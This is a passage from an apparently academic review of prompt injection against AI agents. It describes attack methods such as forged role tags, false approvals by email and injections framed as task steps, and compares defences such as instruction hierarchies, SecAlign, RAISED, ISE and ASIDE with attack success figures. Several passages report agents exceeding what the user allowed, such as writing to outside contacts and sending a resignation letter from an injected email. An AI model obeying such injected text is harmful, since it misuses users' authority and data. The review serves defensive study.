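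But a request that fits the task could succeed without the model judging it legitimate. Rashidi points out that an agent may ignore an instruction because it is irrelevant to the task, without noticing anything wrong with it. A related instruction might draw more attention. The more an instruction resembles the user's task, the more it may also resemble the user's words, and the representational explanation would then predict the same result.

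To separate legitimacy from these influences, an experimenter has to keep the action and its relation to the task the same and change only the reason given for the action. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) comes close. It fixes the task, source, injection location and harmful outcome, and varies only the planted content across 1,343 attacks, each relying on a single kind of reason. Different reasons still need different words, so role probes would be a useful addition on open models.

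### When a true and a false claim look the same

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that even excellent judgement would fail to stop some attacks. In their travel refund example, an employee writes that the head of department has approved the payment. If this is true in one case and a lie in another, but the emails are identical and the assistant has no other evidence, it cannot tell the two cases apart.

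An appendix to the paper turns this into a short proof. Let $o$ stand for everything the assistant has observed when it must decide, including the results of any checks, and let $p$ be the probability that it pays after observing $o$. Since $o$ is the same in both cases, $p$ is too. Therefore

$$\underbrace{p}_{\text{pays when the approval is false}} + \underbrace{(1-p)}_{\text{refuses when the approval is real}} = 1$$

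At least one of the two error rates, for paying false claims or for refusing true ones, must be 50% or more. For example, an assistant that never pays a false claim of this kind will also refuse every matching true one.

The proof makes no assumptions about tokens, attention or training, so it applies more widely than Pant and colleagues' theorem but can't explain why language models in particular are prone to injection. A human clerk with the same email and no way to check it would face the same two error rates. A clerk who paid the false claim would not have shown poor judgement if nothing available contradicted it. GPT-5.2's mistakes in the forwarding experiment were different, because it already had the information it needed when it wrote to outside contacts after the user had reserved that decision.

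Equal error rates don't make the two errors equally bad. Suppose a share $q$ of such requests are false, a wrongful action costs $L$ and a wrongful refusal costs $B$. The assistant does better to refuse whenever

$$qL > (1-q)B$$

If 1% of requests for a salary file are false and a leak does 1,000 times as much harm as a delay, the expected harm is $10B$ from complying and $0.99B$ from refusing, where $B$ is the harm of a delay, so the assistant should refuse. For a request to confirm a meeting, where a mistake might do only twice as much harm as a delay, it should reply. The proof rules out a perfect policy, but a sensible one may still come close for most of what an assistant does.

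Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian limit their result to situations where a legitimate case and a feasible attack look identical after every available check, and they don't prove that such pairs exist in every system. A trusted verifier that tells the assistant whether the action is appropriate would remove the ambiguity. For example, if a company kept its refund approvals in a database that only heads of department could edit, the assistant could look up the refund there instead of relying on the employee's claim. Asking the user also works, but it takes some of the user's time.

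Their more pessimistic conclusion, that fully autonomous agents will always face this trade-off, rests on an informal argument. Attackers can invent an unlimited variety of situations, while each check covers only some of them. The argument is plausible for an assistant with broad duties but much less so for one that handles a single kind of request.

### A real approval that arrives by email

Perfect provenance would be of limited help with the refund. If the mail system could prove who wrote every message, it would confirm that the employee wrote the email, which nobody doubted, but the assistant still would not know whether the head of department had approved the payment.

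Now suppose the head of department sends her approval herself. Proof of authorship is far more useful here, because it rules out a forgery. The assistant still has to work out by other means whether she may approve a sum of that size, whether she means this trip, whether she has since changed her mind, and whether the user wants the assistant to pay refunds at all.

The assistant must also be able to act on what it reads in an email. A rule that emails can inform it but never authorise anything would block the real approval as well as the false one. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian raise this objection to defences that isolate all outside content from the model's decisions. A developer could soften the rule by recording who may approve what, so that a verified message from the head of department could authorise refunds but nothing else. That record would set out the organisation's norms, the part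 of the problem that the semantic explanation emphasises.

### Whether deception counts as prompt injection

An obvious objection is that this stretches the term "prompt injection". Lying to someone in an email is ordinary fraud, and if every lie that fools a model counts as a prompt injection, then it is trivially true that tracking sources can't prevent all prompt injections. The objection has some support in the paper, where the prompt that generated the paired emails describes the permitted techniques as "social engineering, NOT prompt injection", although elsewhere it calls the same emails social engineering prompt injections.

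The best way to decide whether a lie counts as prompt injection is to look at what it achieves. If a false report of approval makes the assistant pay, the employee's text has taken on the head of department's authority, which is prompt injection. A false weather forecast that leads the assistant to recommend an umbrella takes on no one's authority, so the definition still excludes plenty of ordinary deception. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) takes a similar view in terms of access control. It treats indirect injection as a way around authorisation, in which material that entered as data gains the authority to instruct. On this view, the important question is which powers untrusted text can cause the agent to use, however crude or sophisticated the text is.

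This justifies grouping forged role tags with false approvals, since a company that loses its salary file suffers the same harm either way, but it doesn't show that they have the same cause. A model might accept a forged tag because it represents the text as coming from the system, and accept a false approval while correctly representing it as an outsider's claim. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian conclude that injection against autonomous agents is becoming a problem of judgement instead of separation. Their evidence shows that problems of judgement exist and that defences against familiar injections miss them, but it doesn't rule out that confusion about sources still matters, especially as their most successful attack was a forged message from the user.

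### The comparison with human victims

In *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, Schneier and Raghavan describe three kinds of context that people use to judge a request: what they see and hear, who is asking, and what is appropriate for someone in a given job. People weigh these against each other using instinct, experience of who has treated them well or badly, and workplace procedures for approving requests and escalating problems. The essay also describes an "interruption reflex", a tendency to stop and think again when something feels wrong. Schneier and Raghavan argue that models instead reduce all this to similarities between texts, tend to give an answer when they should express uncertainty, and are too accommodating.

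Part of this difference comes from a lack of information. An email assistant may have no memory of past exchanges with a colleague and no way to call her. The experiment with Noah and Lena suggests that models can use such information when they have it.

Recent agents also show something like the reflex that the essay says they lack. *ClawSafety* (2026) describes an agent that received an email from a team's treasurer, its most trusted correspondent, asking for a change of settings. The agent compared the new values with five other files, found that the files agreed with one another but contradicted the email, and reported a likely fraud. Emails from unknown addresses failed regardless of their content. But when all the sources the agent consulted agreed with the fraudulent value, it accepted the change.

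OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* defines prompt injection as a type of social engineering specific to conversational AI and likens it to phishing attacks on people. In a December 2025 post about its Atlas browser, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, like scams and social engineering, is unlikely ever to be fully "solved".

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) reports that early attacks could simply state a command, and that attackers turned to the methods of con artists as models learned to resist. Its example is an email about a company restructuring, which claimed that the reader's assistant was fully authorised to retrieve and submit employee details. The attack worked 50% of the time in tests where the user had asked for thorough research into the day's emails about a new employee process. OpenAI argues that catching such an email with a filter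 is the same problem as detecting a lie, and that the filter often lacks the context to do it.

The claim about con artists concerns the most effective attacks, so it is compatible with Khodayari and colleagues' finding that nearly all injections on the open web are still plain attempts to override the task. But OpenAI gives no counts, so outsiders can't check how far the shift has gone.

The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* calls the comparison misleading because people can learn to recognise scams, whereas only the developer can repair a model. The news site therefore thinks OpenAI is shifting responsibility to its users or suggesting that they should tolerate agents that fall for tricks. The advice to avoid broad prompts does put some of the burden on users. But OpenAI also draws a different lesson from human customer service, where companies expect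 customers to mislead staff sometimes and therefore cap the refunds each employee can give.

An attack found by OpenAI's automated attacker gives a better reason to doubt the comparison. As OpenAI describes it, a user asked the agent in Atlas to write an out-of-office reply. The agent then opened an email containing instructions to send the chief executive a resignation letter on the user's behalf. It treated the instructions as authoritative, sent the letter, and never wrote the out-of-office reply. It is hard to imagine an email that could persuade a human assistant to do this. The agent behaved more like a worker who had mistaken the email for orders from the boss than like the victim of a scam.

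## What training against injection teaches a model

Developers train models to resist injections by showing them many examples and rewarding the right response. The results of this training are also evidence about why injection works. A model that has learned to track where text came from, which Ye and colleagues call "role perception", should resist attacks it has never met, because a new attack still arrives in an email or a web page. If the model has instead learned what known attacks look like, which they call "attack memorization", it should fail when an attack looks different. They blame memorisation for the gap between models' good benchmark scores and their poor record against skilled human attackers.

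### A score for separating instructions from data

Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, proposed a way to measure whether a model carries out text given as an instruction and only processes the same text given as data. Let $s$ be a task, $d$ the data for it and $x$ a short extra command. The model $g$ takes an instruction and some data and produces a distribution over answers. Its separation score is

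$$\mathrm{sep}(g) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathcal{D}\big(g(s,\,x+d),\; g(s+x,\,d)\big)\big]$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ measures how much two distributions differ and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over many cases. If moving the command from the data to the instructions makes no difference, the score is 0.

Nobody can list every possible answer, so Zverev and colleagues look for a single telltale word. In one case the task is to classify the sentiment of a sentence about a product launch, and the extra command is to say what a group of crows is called. The word "murder" will almost certainly appear if the model carries out the command, and almost certainly won't if it only classifies the text. The practical version of the score is the share of commands that the model doesn't carry out when they are in the data, counting only those that it does carry out when they are among the instructions. A second number,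 utility, is the share of all commands that the model carries out when they are among the instructions.

Suppose a model gets ten such commands. It answers eight of them when they are instructions, and six of those eight when they are data. Its separation is 2/8, or 25%, and its utility is 80%. Another model answers only two commands when they are instructions and neither when they are data. Its separation is 100%, but its utility is 20%, so a model can have a high separation score while ignoring most of its instructions. Multiplying separation by utility gives the share of commands that a model answers as instructions and ignores as data, which is 20% for both models.

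Nine models from 2024 or earlier had separation scores between 13.3% and 73.2% on 9,160 cases. GPT-4 scored 20.8%, lower than GPT-3.5. Zverev and colleagues suggest that more capable models tend to do both tasks because they are better at doing two at once. Their setup also put the data in the user's message, which developers train models to answer. When the prompt explained which block was data, GPT-4's score rose to 95.3%, though GPT-4 had helped generate the test cases.

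Zverev and colleagues then trained seven open models to prefer answers that ignored the extra command in the data. The table shows percentages before and after this training. The last column, which is not in the paper, is the product of the other two.

| Model | Separation | Utility | Correct in both places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starling-LM-7B | 14.0 → 95.5 | 86.9 → 77.4 | 12 → 74 |
| Llama-3 (8B) | 30.8 → 98.4 | 86.0 → 51.6 | 26 → 51 |
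| Gemma-2B | 73.2 → 95.0 | 36.7 → 30.1 | 27 → 29 |
| Llama-2 (7B) | 44.3 → 93.3 | 83.3 → 16.5 | 37 → 15 |
| Average of all seven | 37.5 → 95.5 | 67.8 → 50.0 | 22 → 48 |

After training, six of the seven models handled more commands correctly in both places, so training did more than make them unresponsive. But the average was 48%, far below the separation score of 95.5%, and Llama-2 became worse overall.

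The score also can't show how a model tells the two places apart. The instructions always come before the data, so a model that obeys whatever is near the beginning would score as well as one that reads the role tags. Later work still relies on the score, including *ASIDE* (2025), which changes the vectors that represent the tokens.

### Training on a ranking of sources

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) introduced the training that OpenAI uses to make models rank their sources. System messages rank highest, followed by the user's messages and then tool output. A model should follow a lower-ranking instruction if it agrees with the higher-ranking ones, and ignore it if it conflicts with them.

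The training data therefore has two parts. For instructions that agree, Wallace and colleagues split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into pieces, put the pieces at different levels, and trained the model to give the answer it would have given to the whole request. For instructions that conflict, they trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranking one. To make injections for web pages, they trained another model and rewarded it whenever its text confused the original model. They treated every instruction on a web page as a conflict, so the model could do well on these examples by never following instructions from web pages.

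Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo this way. Robustness improved by up to 63% on the main tests, and by up to 34% on kinds of attack left out of the training, including injections through tools other than the browser. The model also became more likely to refuse some harmless requests that looked like attacks. They concluded that the model had "learned to internalize the instruction hierarchy", though they expected that strong attacks would still work.

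Success on new kinds of attack is evidence against pure memorisation of phrases. But one of the improvements is hard to explain by the ranking. The paper reports that resistance to jailbreaks rose by over 30%, and its appendix says the researchers put those jailbreaks in the system message. Text there has the highest rank, so a model that had learned only to obey the ranking would have had no new reason to refuse. The trained model probably learned something about what manipulative text looks like.

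*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the idea to five levels, with a penalty that depends on how serious the violation is. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) argues that ordinary training data also teaches a ranking, because in most recorded conversations the assistant does what the system prompt tells it. On this view, a model learns without special training to trust system and user text more than tool output. Attacks that forge role tags support this, since a forged tag would have no effect on a model that ignored tags.

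### Training on preferred and rejected answers

An older defence called StruQ trains a model on prompts that contain an injection, using only the answer to the real instruction as the target. If $x$ is the prompt and $y_w$ is the good answer, the loss is $-\log p(y_w \mid x)$. Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, argue that this never teaches the model which answer to avoid. They add a rejected answer $y_l$, which obeys the injection. In the running example, $x$ is the inbox with the stranger's request in it, $y_w$ is a summary and $y_l$ is an answer that sends the spreadsheet. No human has to label anything, since the researchers know which instruction they injected.

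SecAlign trains on these triples with preference optimisation. In the form called direct preference optimisation (DPO), the researchers compare the model in training with a frozen copy of the original. Let $G(y)$ be the logarithm of the probability that the model in training gives to an answer $y$, minus the logarithm of the probability that the frozen copy gives to it. $G(y)$ is positive if training has made the answer more likely. The loss is

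$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[G(y_w) - G(y_l)]\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ is a constant, such as 0.1. At the start the two models are identical, the bracket is 0 and the loss is 0.69. The loss falls as the good answer gains on the bad one.

The loss can fall even if the good answer becomes less likely. If training halves the probability of the summary and cuts the probability of sending the spreadsheet to a thousandth of its earlier value, the loss drops to 0.43. Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026), in *RAISED*, use this property to explain why such training can change a model's behaviour when no attack is present.

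Chen and colleagues trained on two simple attack formats and tested on others. Handwritten attacks never succeeded. Nonsense strings optimised with full access to the model mostly succeeded less than 10% of the time, at most a quarter as often as against StruQ. They conclude that the defence generalises to "unknown and yet-to-come attacks".

A model could generalise this way without tracking the source of text. In the paper's examples, the injection is a separate task that follows the real one, such as a question about dinosaurs after a request for some code. A model could resist the injection just by ignoring any second, unrelated task, whatever phrases or nonsense surround it. SecAlign++, a later version of SecAlign, blocks one shortcut of this kind by putting the injection before or after the data at random. But in the tests on contextual emails, SecAlign's resistance to recognisable injections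 did not carry over to ordinary requests that exceeded what the user had allowed.

### Task type and position as shortcuts

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, noticed that the usual tests can't distinguish the two kinds of learning, because the attack is always in the low-ranking role. They trained a GPT-3.5 model using the method of Wallace and colleagues, then gave it system prompts that told it to refuse certain requests, such as those for specific investment advice. To tell the two kinds of learning apart, they added a sentence cancelling the restriction, either to the user's message or to the system prompt itself. The table shows how often each model refused.

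| Model | Cancellation in the user's message | Cancellation in the system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Before the training | 100% | 74% |
| After the training | 99.8% | 99.2% |

Only the developer has the right to cancel the developer's restriction, and the original model made some allowance for this. The trained model refused almost every time, whether the user or the developer had written the sentence cancelling the restriction, which suggests that it reacted to the sentence rather than its source. The evidence is limited because the dataset had only 50 samples, and a cautious refusal isn't clearly wrong when a system prompt contradicts itself by setting a rule and then cancelling it. Still, training on a ranking of sources should have made the model more sensitive to the source, and here it made the model less sensitive.

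Wang and colleagues next trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on about 2,300 harmless examples, so that it had no attacks to memorise. In each example, the user's message could be read as either data or a request. In one, the system prompt asks whether a question calls for a fact, an opinion or a hypothetical answer, and the user writes "What if humans could live forever?" The right response is "Hypothetical". The researchers then tested the model on real attacks, none of which resembled the training data.

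After training, the model resisted 86% to 90% of attacks in two test sets and 33% in two others, up from at most 10%. But it still obeyed some crude attacks that asked for tasks like those in the training data, such as checking grammar. Swapping the contents of the system prompt and the user's message hardly changed the model's answers. It had learned to treat certain tasks as instructions wherever they appeared. Adding swapped examples to the training data raised resistance in the two harder test sets from 33% to 96% in one and 72% in the other.

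With that shortcut closed, the model relied on position instead. It treated text near the beginning as the instruction and gave later system text no more authority than the user's. Adding general remarks to the system prompt before the main instruction cut the model's success against a simple attack from 100% to below 50%, while adding them after the instruction did much less harm. Blank tokens had a similar effect, and so did changing only the numbers that encode each token's position. This reliance on position fits well with Ye and colleagues' finding that gpt-oss-20b represents early text as system text.

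Both shortcuts arise because the tag, the order of the messages and the type of task all predicted the role in the training data, so a model could reduce its loss by using any of them. Wang and colleagues suspect that when this training begins, models are already good at marking the first tokens of a text and much worse at using role tags, which are rare in their pretraining text. Each new set of examples can remove one shortcut but may leave others that nobody has tested for.

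They therefore tried to make the real boundary easier to detect by leaving a gap of 256 or 512 in the position numbers between the system prompt and the user's message. After training on the original examples, this raised Llama's resistance on the two harder test sets from 33% to 62% and 37%. Adjusting the vectors of the tag tokens themselves barely helped. A clearer signal of source evidently makes it easier for a model to learn to tell the roles apart, but these results cover only two small models and two roles.

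### Attackers who can revise their text

A fixed test set measures how a model handles attacks written before the attacker saw the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection with attackers who could observe the result and try again. Some attackers were programs in which a language model proposed text and learned from feedback, and others were the more than 500 participants in a public competition. Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers had usually reported success rates near zero.

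Training-based defences did no better than the rest. StruQ failed in every case tested. Meta SecAlign, the 70-billion-parameter model built with the later version of SecAlign, let through 2% of the attacks in AgentDojo's fixed set, but an adaptive search raised the attack success rate to 96%. Shilov and colleagues also broke SecAlign with trained attackers.

The 96% shows that the defence has gaps, but we can't tell from it whether these models had learned more than a set of memorised attacks. Nasr and colleagues point out that image classifiers failed in the same way. A classifier trained on a fixed set of altered pictures soon failed against new alterations, and training helped much more when researchers searched for the worst alterations during training. An image classifier has no users or tools to confuse with each other. A language model that is fairly good at telling where text comes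 from would also get some inputs wrong, and a patient attacker would find them.

When attackers were free to choose their approach, they exploited both structural and semantic weaknesses. Most of the successful attacks on StruQ imitated a system prompt, which shouldn't have worked on a model that tracked where its text came from. The paper's example of an attack on a prompt-based defence presented the attacker's task as a step that the user's request required, which can work even if the model correctly identifies the text as tool output.

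### Attack success on recent models

Published success rates for recent models range from under 1% to over 95%, largely because the tests differ. The table lists some of them.

| Model | Test | Could the attacker adapt? | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Public competition run by Dziemian and colleagues | Yes, over many attempts | 0.5% of attempts |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Same competition | Yes, over many attempts | 8.5% of attempts |
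| Claude Opus 4.5 | Automated attacks, May 2026, cited by Ye and colleagues | Not specified | 11% |
| GPT-5.4 | Same automated attacks | Not specified | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Forged permission, by Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian | Yes, up to 45 attempts per scenario | 96.7% of scenarios |
| Qwen3.8-27B | AgentDojo, run by Dhouib and colleagues | No | 5.8% |
| Gemma-4-12B | AgentDojo, run by Dhouib and colleagues | No | 39.5% |

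Claude Opus 4.5 appears twice, with attack success rates that differ by a factor of about 20. The competition used a stricter test than most, because the agent also had to hide the harm, and it reported the rate per attempt. If attempts were independent, a rate of 0.5% would give an attacker a 39% chance of at least one success in 100 tries. The forged permissions succeeded far more often because the attacker could revise each email and because the assistant only had to send an email the user hadn't authorised.

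Anthropic and OpenAI have released newer models since these tests. Ye and colleagues note that the leading developers now test mainly against iterative or adaptive attacks, and give GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 as examples. They describe the improvement since late 2025 as modest and expect skilled people to do better than the automated attacks of May 2026.

Ye and colleagues also describe a fault that appears without an attacker. Claude sometimes writes text in its own turn that sounds like a user's command, then treats that text as a real instruction later in the conversation. Training on known injections would do little to prevent this, because the text contains no sign of an attack. An agent that makes this mistake could grant itself the user's permission. They cite individual cases and give no rate, but one would expect this mistake from a model that infers who is speaking from style.

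### Training a model to behave as if the injection were absent

In October 2026 Dhouib and colleagues offered a different answer to the question of what a model should learn. Under their method, RAISED, a model that reads an inbox with an injection should behave as the original model would have behaved if the injection weren't there. They start with two copies of a model. The frozen copy, called the teacher, reads the clean version of a task. The other copy, the student, reads the same text either clean or with an injection in some of the tool output. Training minimises

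$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q_i \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid h'_i)\big)$$

Here $q_i$ contains the teacher's probabilities for the next token at position $i$, $h'_i$ is the student's context at that position, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures the difference between the student's and teacher's distributions, which is 0 when they agree. This loss trains the student to match the teacher's whole distribution, whereas DPO only trains a model to raise the probability of one answer relative to another.

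The model also creates its own training material by inventing 10,000 small tasks with working tools, solving them, and writing the injections. Many of the tasks require it to act on advice from a tool, such as looking up a verification code that a service has emailed. Dhouib and colleagues included these tasks because they had found that other training made models distrust such advice. On seven harmless tasks of this sort, the original Gemma-4-12B and the RAISED model both finished all seven. Gemma finished none after ordinary supervised training against injections, and three after SecAlign++. The researchers chose these cases to illustrate the problem, so the results don't show how common it is.

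These failures occurred with no attack present, so the model wasn't simply recognising one. SecAlign++ may have taught it to discount tool output in general, which would be a crude way of tracking the source, or to discount anything outside the user's message that sounds like an instruction.

The table compares the methods on AgentDojo.

| Model | Training | Attack success | Tasks completed without attack | Tasks completed under attack |
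|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | None | 39.5% | 84.5% | 64.0% |
| Gemma-4-12B | SecAlign++ | 1.1% | 77.3% | 74.8% |
| Gemma-4-12B | RAISED | 1.0% | 83.5% | 80.5% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | None | 11.7% | 48.5% | 39.9% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | SecAlign++ | 4.0% | 50.2% | 47.7% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | RAISED | 0.5% | 50.2% | 46.4% |

Gemma clearly stays more useful after RAISED than after SecAlign++. The gap is larger on AgentDyn, where it completed 60.0% of harmless tasks after RAISED and 45.6% after SecAlign++. The models' security is less certain, because all the attacks were fixed in advance. The results for Qwen3.8-27B are a good reason for caution. RAISED reduced attack success on that model from 5.8% to 0.9%, but so did putting markers around tool output and telling the model not to obey anything inside them. Nasr and colleagues had broken a defence of that kind more than 95% of the time.

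Dhouib and colleagues tried an attack that learns by trial and error. Against most combinations of model and defence, it never succeeded, so it had nothing to learn from. They do not count this as robustness and leave the question open.

### What happens to the hidden states

Dhouib and colleagues also examined whether the injection has less effect inside the trained model. They had Gemma read clean and injected versions of 88 AgentDojo cases, with the same continuation after both versions of each case. At each of Gemma's 48 layers, they measured how much the injection changed the hidden states, relative to their size. The effect peaked around layer 31.

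| Gemma-4-12B | Change in hidden states at layer 31 | Starts the injected tool call |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.45 | 62.5% |
| SecAlign++ | 0.29 | 13.9% |
| RAISED | 0.23 | 12.5% |

After training, the injection still changes the model's hidden states about half as much as before. Its effect in the early layers looks similar in all three models, so the trained models still process the injected text, and training mostly changes its influence in later layers. In the last column, which covers 72 of the cases, SecAlign++ and RAISED differ by only one case, so RAISED's lower figure at layer 31 made hardly any difference to this behaviour.

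A smaller change at layer 31 could mean that the model recognised the stranger's line as coming from an email, or that it recognised the line as a typical attack. Role probes could have distinguished between these explanations, but Dhouib and colleagues didn't use any.

The training data suggest that RAISED teaches the student to judge whether text helps with the user's task rather than to track role tags. The useful advice and the injection both arrive in tool output, under the same tag, so the student can't use the tag to decide which one to act on. Wording is also a poor guide, because the researchers had some of the useful advice phrased like an injection. The remaining cue is relevance to the task, which most injections probably lack because the model that writes them never sees the user's request. If the student has learned to ignore text that doesn't fit the task, RAISED has improved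 its judgement but not its ability to track where text comes from. The attacks most likely to get through would then be those that look like the next step of the task.

The method also has a drawback that its scores don't measure. The ideal student model summarises the inbox as though the stranger had never asked for the salary file, so it doesn't warn the user about the request.

### How to tell tracking from recognition

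Falling attack success rates can't refute the architectural explanation, which is consistent with a trained model making very few mistakes. They could refute the representational explanation for a particular model, but only if they fell because the model stopped misreading roles. The model may instead still represent the injected request as the user's but have learned to discount it.

Comparing Llama 3.3 70B with Meta SecAlign would help to decide, and the weights of both are public. The injections should imitate users in styles absent from the training examples. For each model, researchers would train new role probes, use them to measure how strongly the injected words register as user text, and record whether the attack works. Four results are possible for the trained model.

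| User score of the injected text | Attacks in the new styles | What the training taught |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Fail | The model tracks the source better |
| Stays high | Fail | The model recognises attacks in general but still misreads roles |
| Stays high | Succeed | The model recognises only familiar attacks |
| Falls | Succeed | The model tracks the source better but still judges the request badly |

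Because a probe can miss part of how a model represents the tag, the researchers should also test the model by moving the same words into the user's own message. A model that tracks the source should then carry out the request, while one that recognises attacks by their wording should still refuse, as Wang and colleagues' trained GPT-3.5 did.

Adaptive attackers could then supply the harder examples. If their successful attacks still imitate users and system prompts, as they did against StruQ, the training has not fixed the structural fault. If imitation stops working and only plausible lies succeed, the remaining fault is in the model's judgement. The attacks that Hofer and colleagues found to work on GPT-5 look more like plausible lies, but only OpenAI can check how GPT-5 represented the source of those attacks.

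## What separation built into the system repairs

If injection works because a model has no reliable label for where text came from, then supplying one should stop attacks. Developers have tried adding the label to the vectors that enter the model, changing how the network treats labelled text, and enforcing the separation between sources with a program outside the model.

### A vector for each source

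Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, start from a weakness of role tags. Only a few tokens in a prompt are tags, and their influence may fade over a long document. In their method, ISE, software tells the model whether each token belongs to the system prompt, the user's request, outside data or the model's own output. The model then adds a learned vector for that source:

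$$e'_m = e_m + s_{h_m}$$

Here $e_m$ is the usual starting vector of token $m$, $h_m$ is its source, and $s_{h_m}$ is the vector for that source. Suppose "send" starts as $(3, 1)$, the user's vector is $(1, 0)$ and the data vector is $(-1, 2)$. Adding the source vector turns "send" into $(4, 1)$ in the user's request and $(2, 3)$ in the stranger's email. A forged role tag in the email also gets the data vector, so it no longer matches a real tag. But the stranger still chooses the words, and training still determines how later layers respond to the source vector.

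Wu and colleagues tested 17 ways of making Llama-2-13B print the word "hacked". The table gives average attack success rates for prompts whose sections were marked by either ordinary text headings or reserved tokens.

| Training data | Section markers | Without source vectors | With source vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | Text headings | 75.3% | 75.5% |
| No attacks | Reserved tokens | 75.2% | 49.0% |
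| Includes attacks | Text headings | 10.0% | 5.4% |
| Includes attacks | Reserved tokens | 0.3% | 0.2% |

In the first row, every token had an unforgeable label, but the model was no safer. Headings and source vectors always agree in ordinary training data, so the model may have learned to rely on the headings, which an attacker can copy. That can't fully explain the result, because reserved tokens also agree with the vectors, and the vectors did help when used with those tokens. Training on attacks made a much larger difference than the vectors, although the test attacks closely resembled the ones in the training data.

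An appendix to the paper reports a more revealing test on Llama-3-8B. The researchers mislabeled the data section by giving it the user's vector, then measured how often a plain injected command succeeded.

| Training data | No source vectors | Correct vectors | User's vector on the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversations | 35.6% | 17.8% | 23.6% |
| The same, plus varied system prompts | 38.5% | 22.1% | 28.4% |
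| The same, plus attacks | 16.4% | 13.0% | 23.1% |

In the first two rows, the wrong label on the injected words cancelled only about a third of the improvement. The rest must come from something else, perhaps the role tags, which stayed correct, or other effects of training with the vectors. In the last row, the wrong label made the model more vulnerable than the one with no vectors. The model with vectors seems to have learned from the attacks to rely on the label.

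Wu and colleagues also let GPT-4o revise injections against each model. The source vectors reduced attack success from 60% to 43% in the first model, from 87% to 65% in the second and from 35% to 30% in the third. The vectors made almost no difference against adaptive jailbreaks on 50 harmful requests, where the models answered safely in at most 4% of cases. The researchers had not expected them to help there, since the vectors distinguish kinds of instruction and the training data contained no jailbreaks.

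### Rotating the data

*ASIDE* uses a fixed operation instead of a learned vector. Instruction tokens keep their usual starting vectors. For data tokens, the model splits the vector into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by 90 degrees:

$$(a, b) \;\mapsto\; (-b,\, a)$$

In the two-dimensional example, the vector for "send" stays at $(3, 1)$ in an instruction and is rotated 90 degrees to $(-1, 3)$ in an email. The rotation preserves the vector's length and adds no parameters. Developers can apply it to an existing model, but the model then needs further training to learn what rotated text means.

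The paper gives the example of an email client whose software labels the user's request as an instruction and every message as data, so a sender can't prevent the rotation of his text. He can still write anything, and his email gets the same label as one from a colleague.

The experiment is a good test of the label because it holds much else constant. The researchers trained six base models on about 52,000 ordinary tasks with no attacks. They compared the rotation with ISE and with an ordinary architecture that had the same training, special tokens around each section, and a prompt explaining which part was data. For four of the models, the table compares the ordinary architecture with ASIDE on separation and utility, the two scores that Zverev and colleagues introduced. The last column, which is not in the paper, is again the product of the two scores.

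| Model | Separation | Utility | Correct in both places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 68.7 → 81.0 | 38.8 → 39.1 | 27 → 32 |
| Llama 2 13B | 67.3 → 80.9 | 60.3 → 61.9 | 41 → 50 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41.8 → 64.1 | 71.7 → 72.6 | 30 → 47 |
| Qwen3 8B | 45.3 → 71.4 | 58.9 → 66.3 | 27 → 47 |

The other two models gained separation but lost utility, which fell from 70.3% to 63.0% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 45.0% to 25.3% for Mistral 7B. Mistral also had the largest gain in separation, 44 points. The researchers attribute its drop in utility to a brittle measure, because its score on AlpacaEval, where another model judges the quality of answers, rose slightly. But a model that carries out fewer commands wherever they appear will also carry out fewer of the attacker's.

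The paper then measures attack success on BIPIA, a benchmark of indirect injections, and on the "hacked" attacks. The table gives averages over all six models.

| Test | Ordinary architecture | ISE | ASIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, text | 14.7% | 12.3% | 4.9% |
| BIPIA, code | 15.3% | 14.6% | 8.8% |
| "Hacked", command at the end of the data | 45.6% | 46.2% | 28.1% |
| "Hacked", command at both ends | 45.0% | 50.8% | 36.0% |

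(The averages for ISE come from the paper's results for each model. Its text reports a slight improvement for ISE on the last test, which those results don't show.)

These averages combine very different results for different models. With the command at the end, ASIDE reduced attack success from 33.4% to 9.6% on Mistral, but only from 43.3% to 41.3% on Llama 3.1 and from 44.3% to 43.7% on Llama 2 7B. All the attacks were fixed in advance, so the results don't show how well ASIDE would work against an attacker who revised the text.

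The success rates for the "hacked" attacks may also be too high. Both papers count an attack as successful if the word "hacked" appears anywhere in the answer. An assistant can therefore count as compromised if it translates the email, including the injected line, or warns the user about that line.

### The label inside the network

To see what happens to the label after the first layer, the researchers trained linear probes to distinguish instruction tokens from data tokens. In half of the examples, they replaced the data with another instruction so that wording would be a poor guide. In Llama 3.1 8B with the ordinary architecture, a probe could reliably separate the two only after several layers. With ASIDE, the probe was 100% accurate from the start, and separation in later layers stayed better than with the other methods. ISE also began at 100%, but its advantage over the ordinary model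 mostly disappeared in later layers.

A second probe used a direction in the model's internal representations that distinguishes instructions from other text. In the ordinary model, 39% of the tokens in injected commands fell on the instruction side, compared with 15% under ASIDE. So the model represented the same words less like an instruction when they carried the data label.

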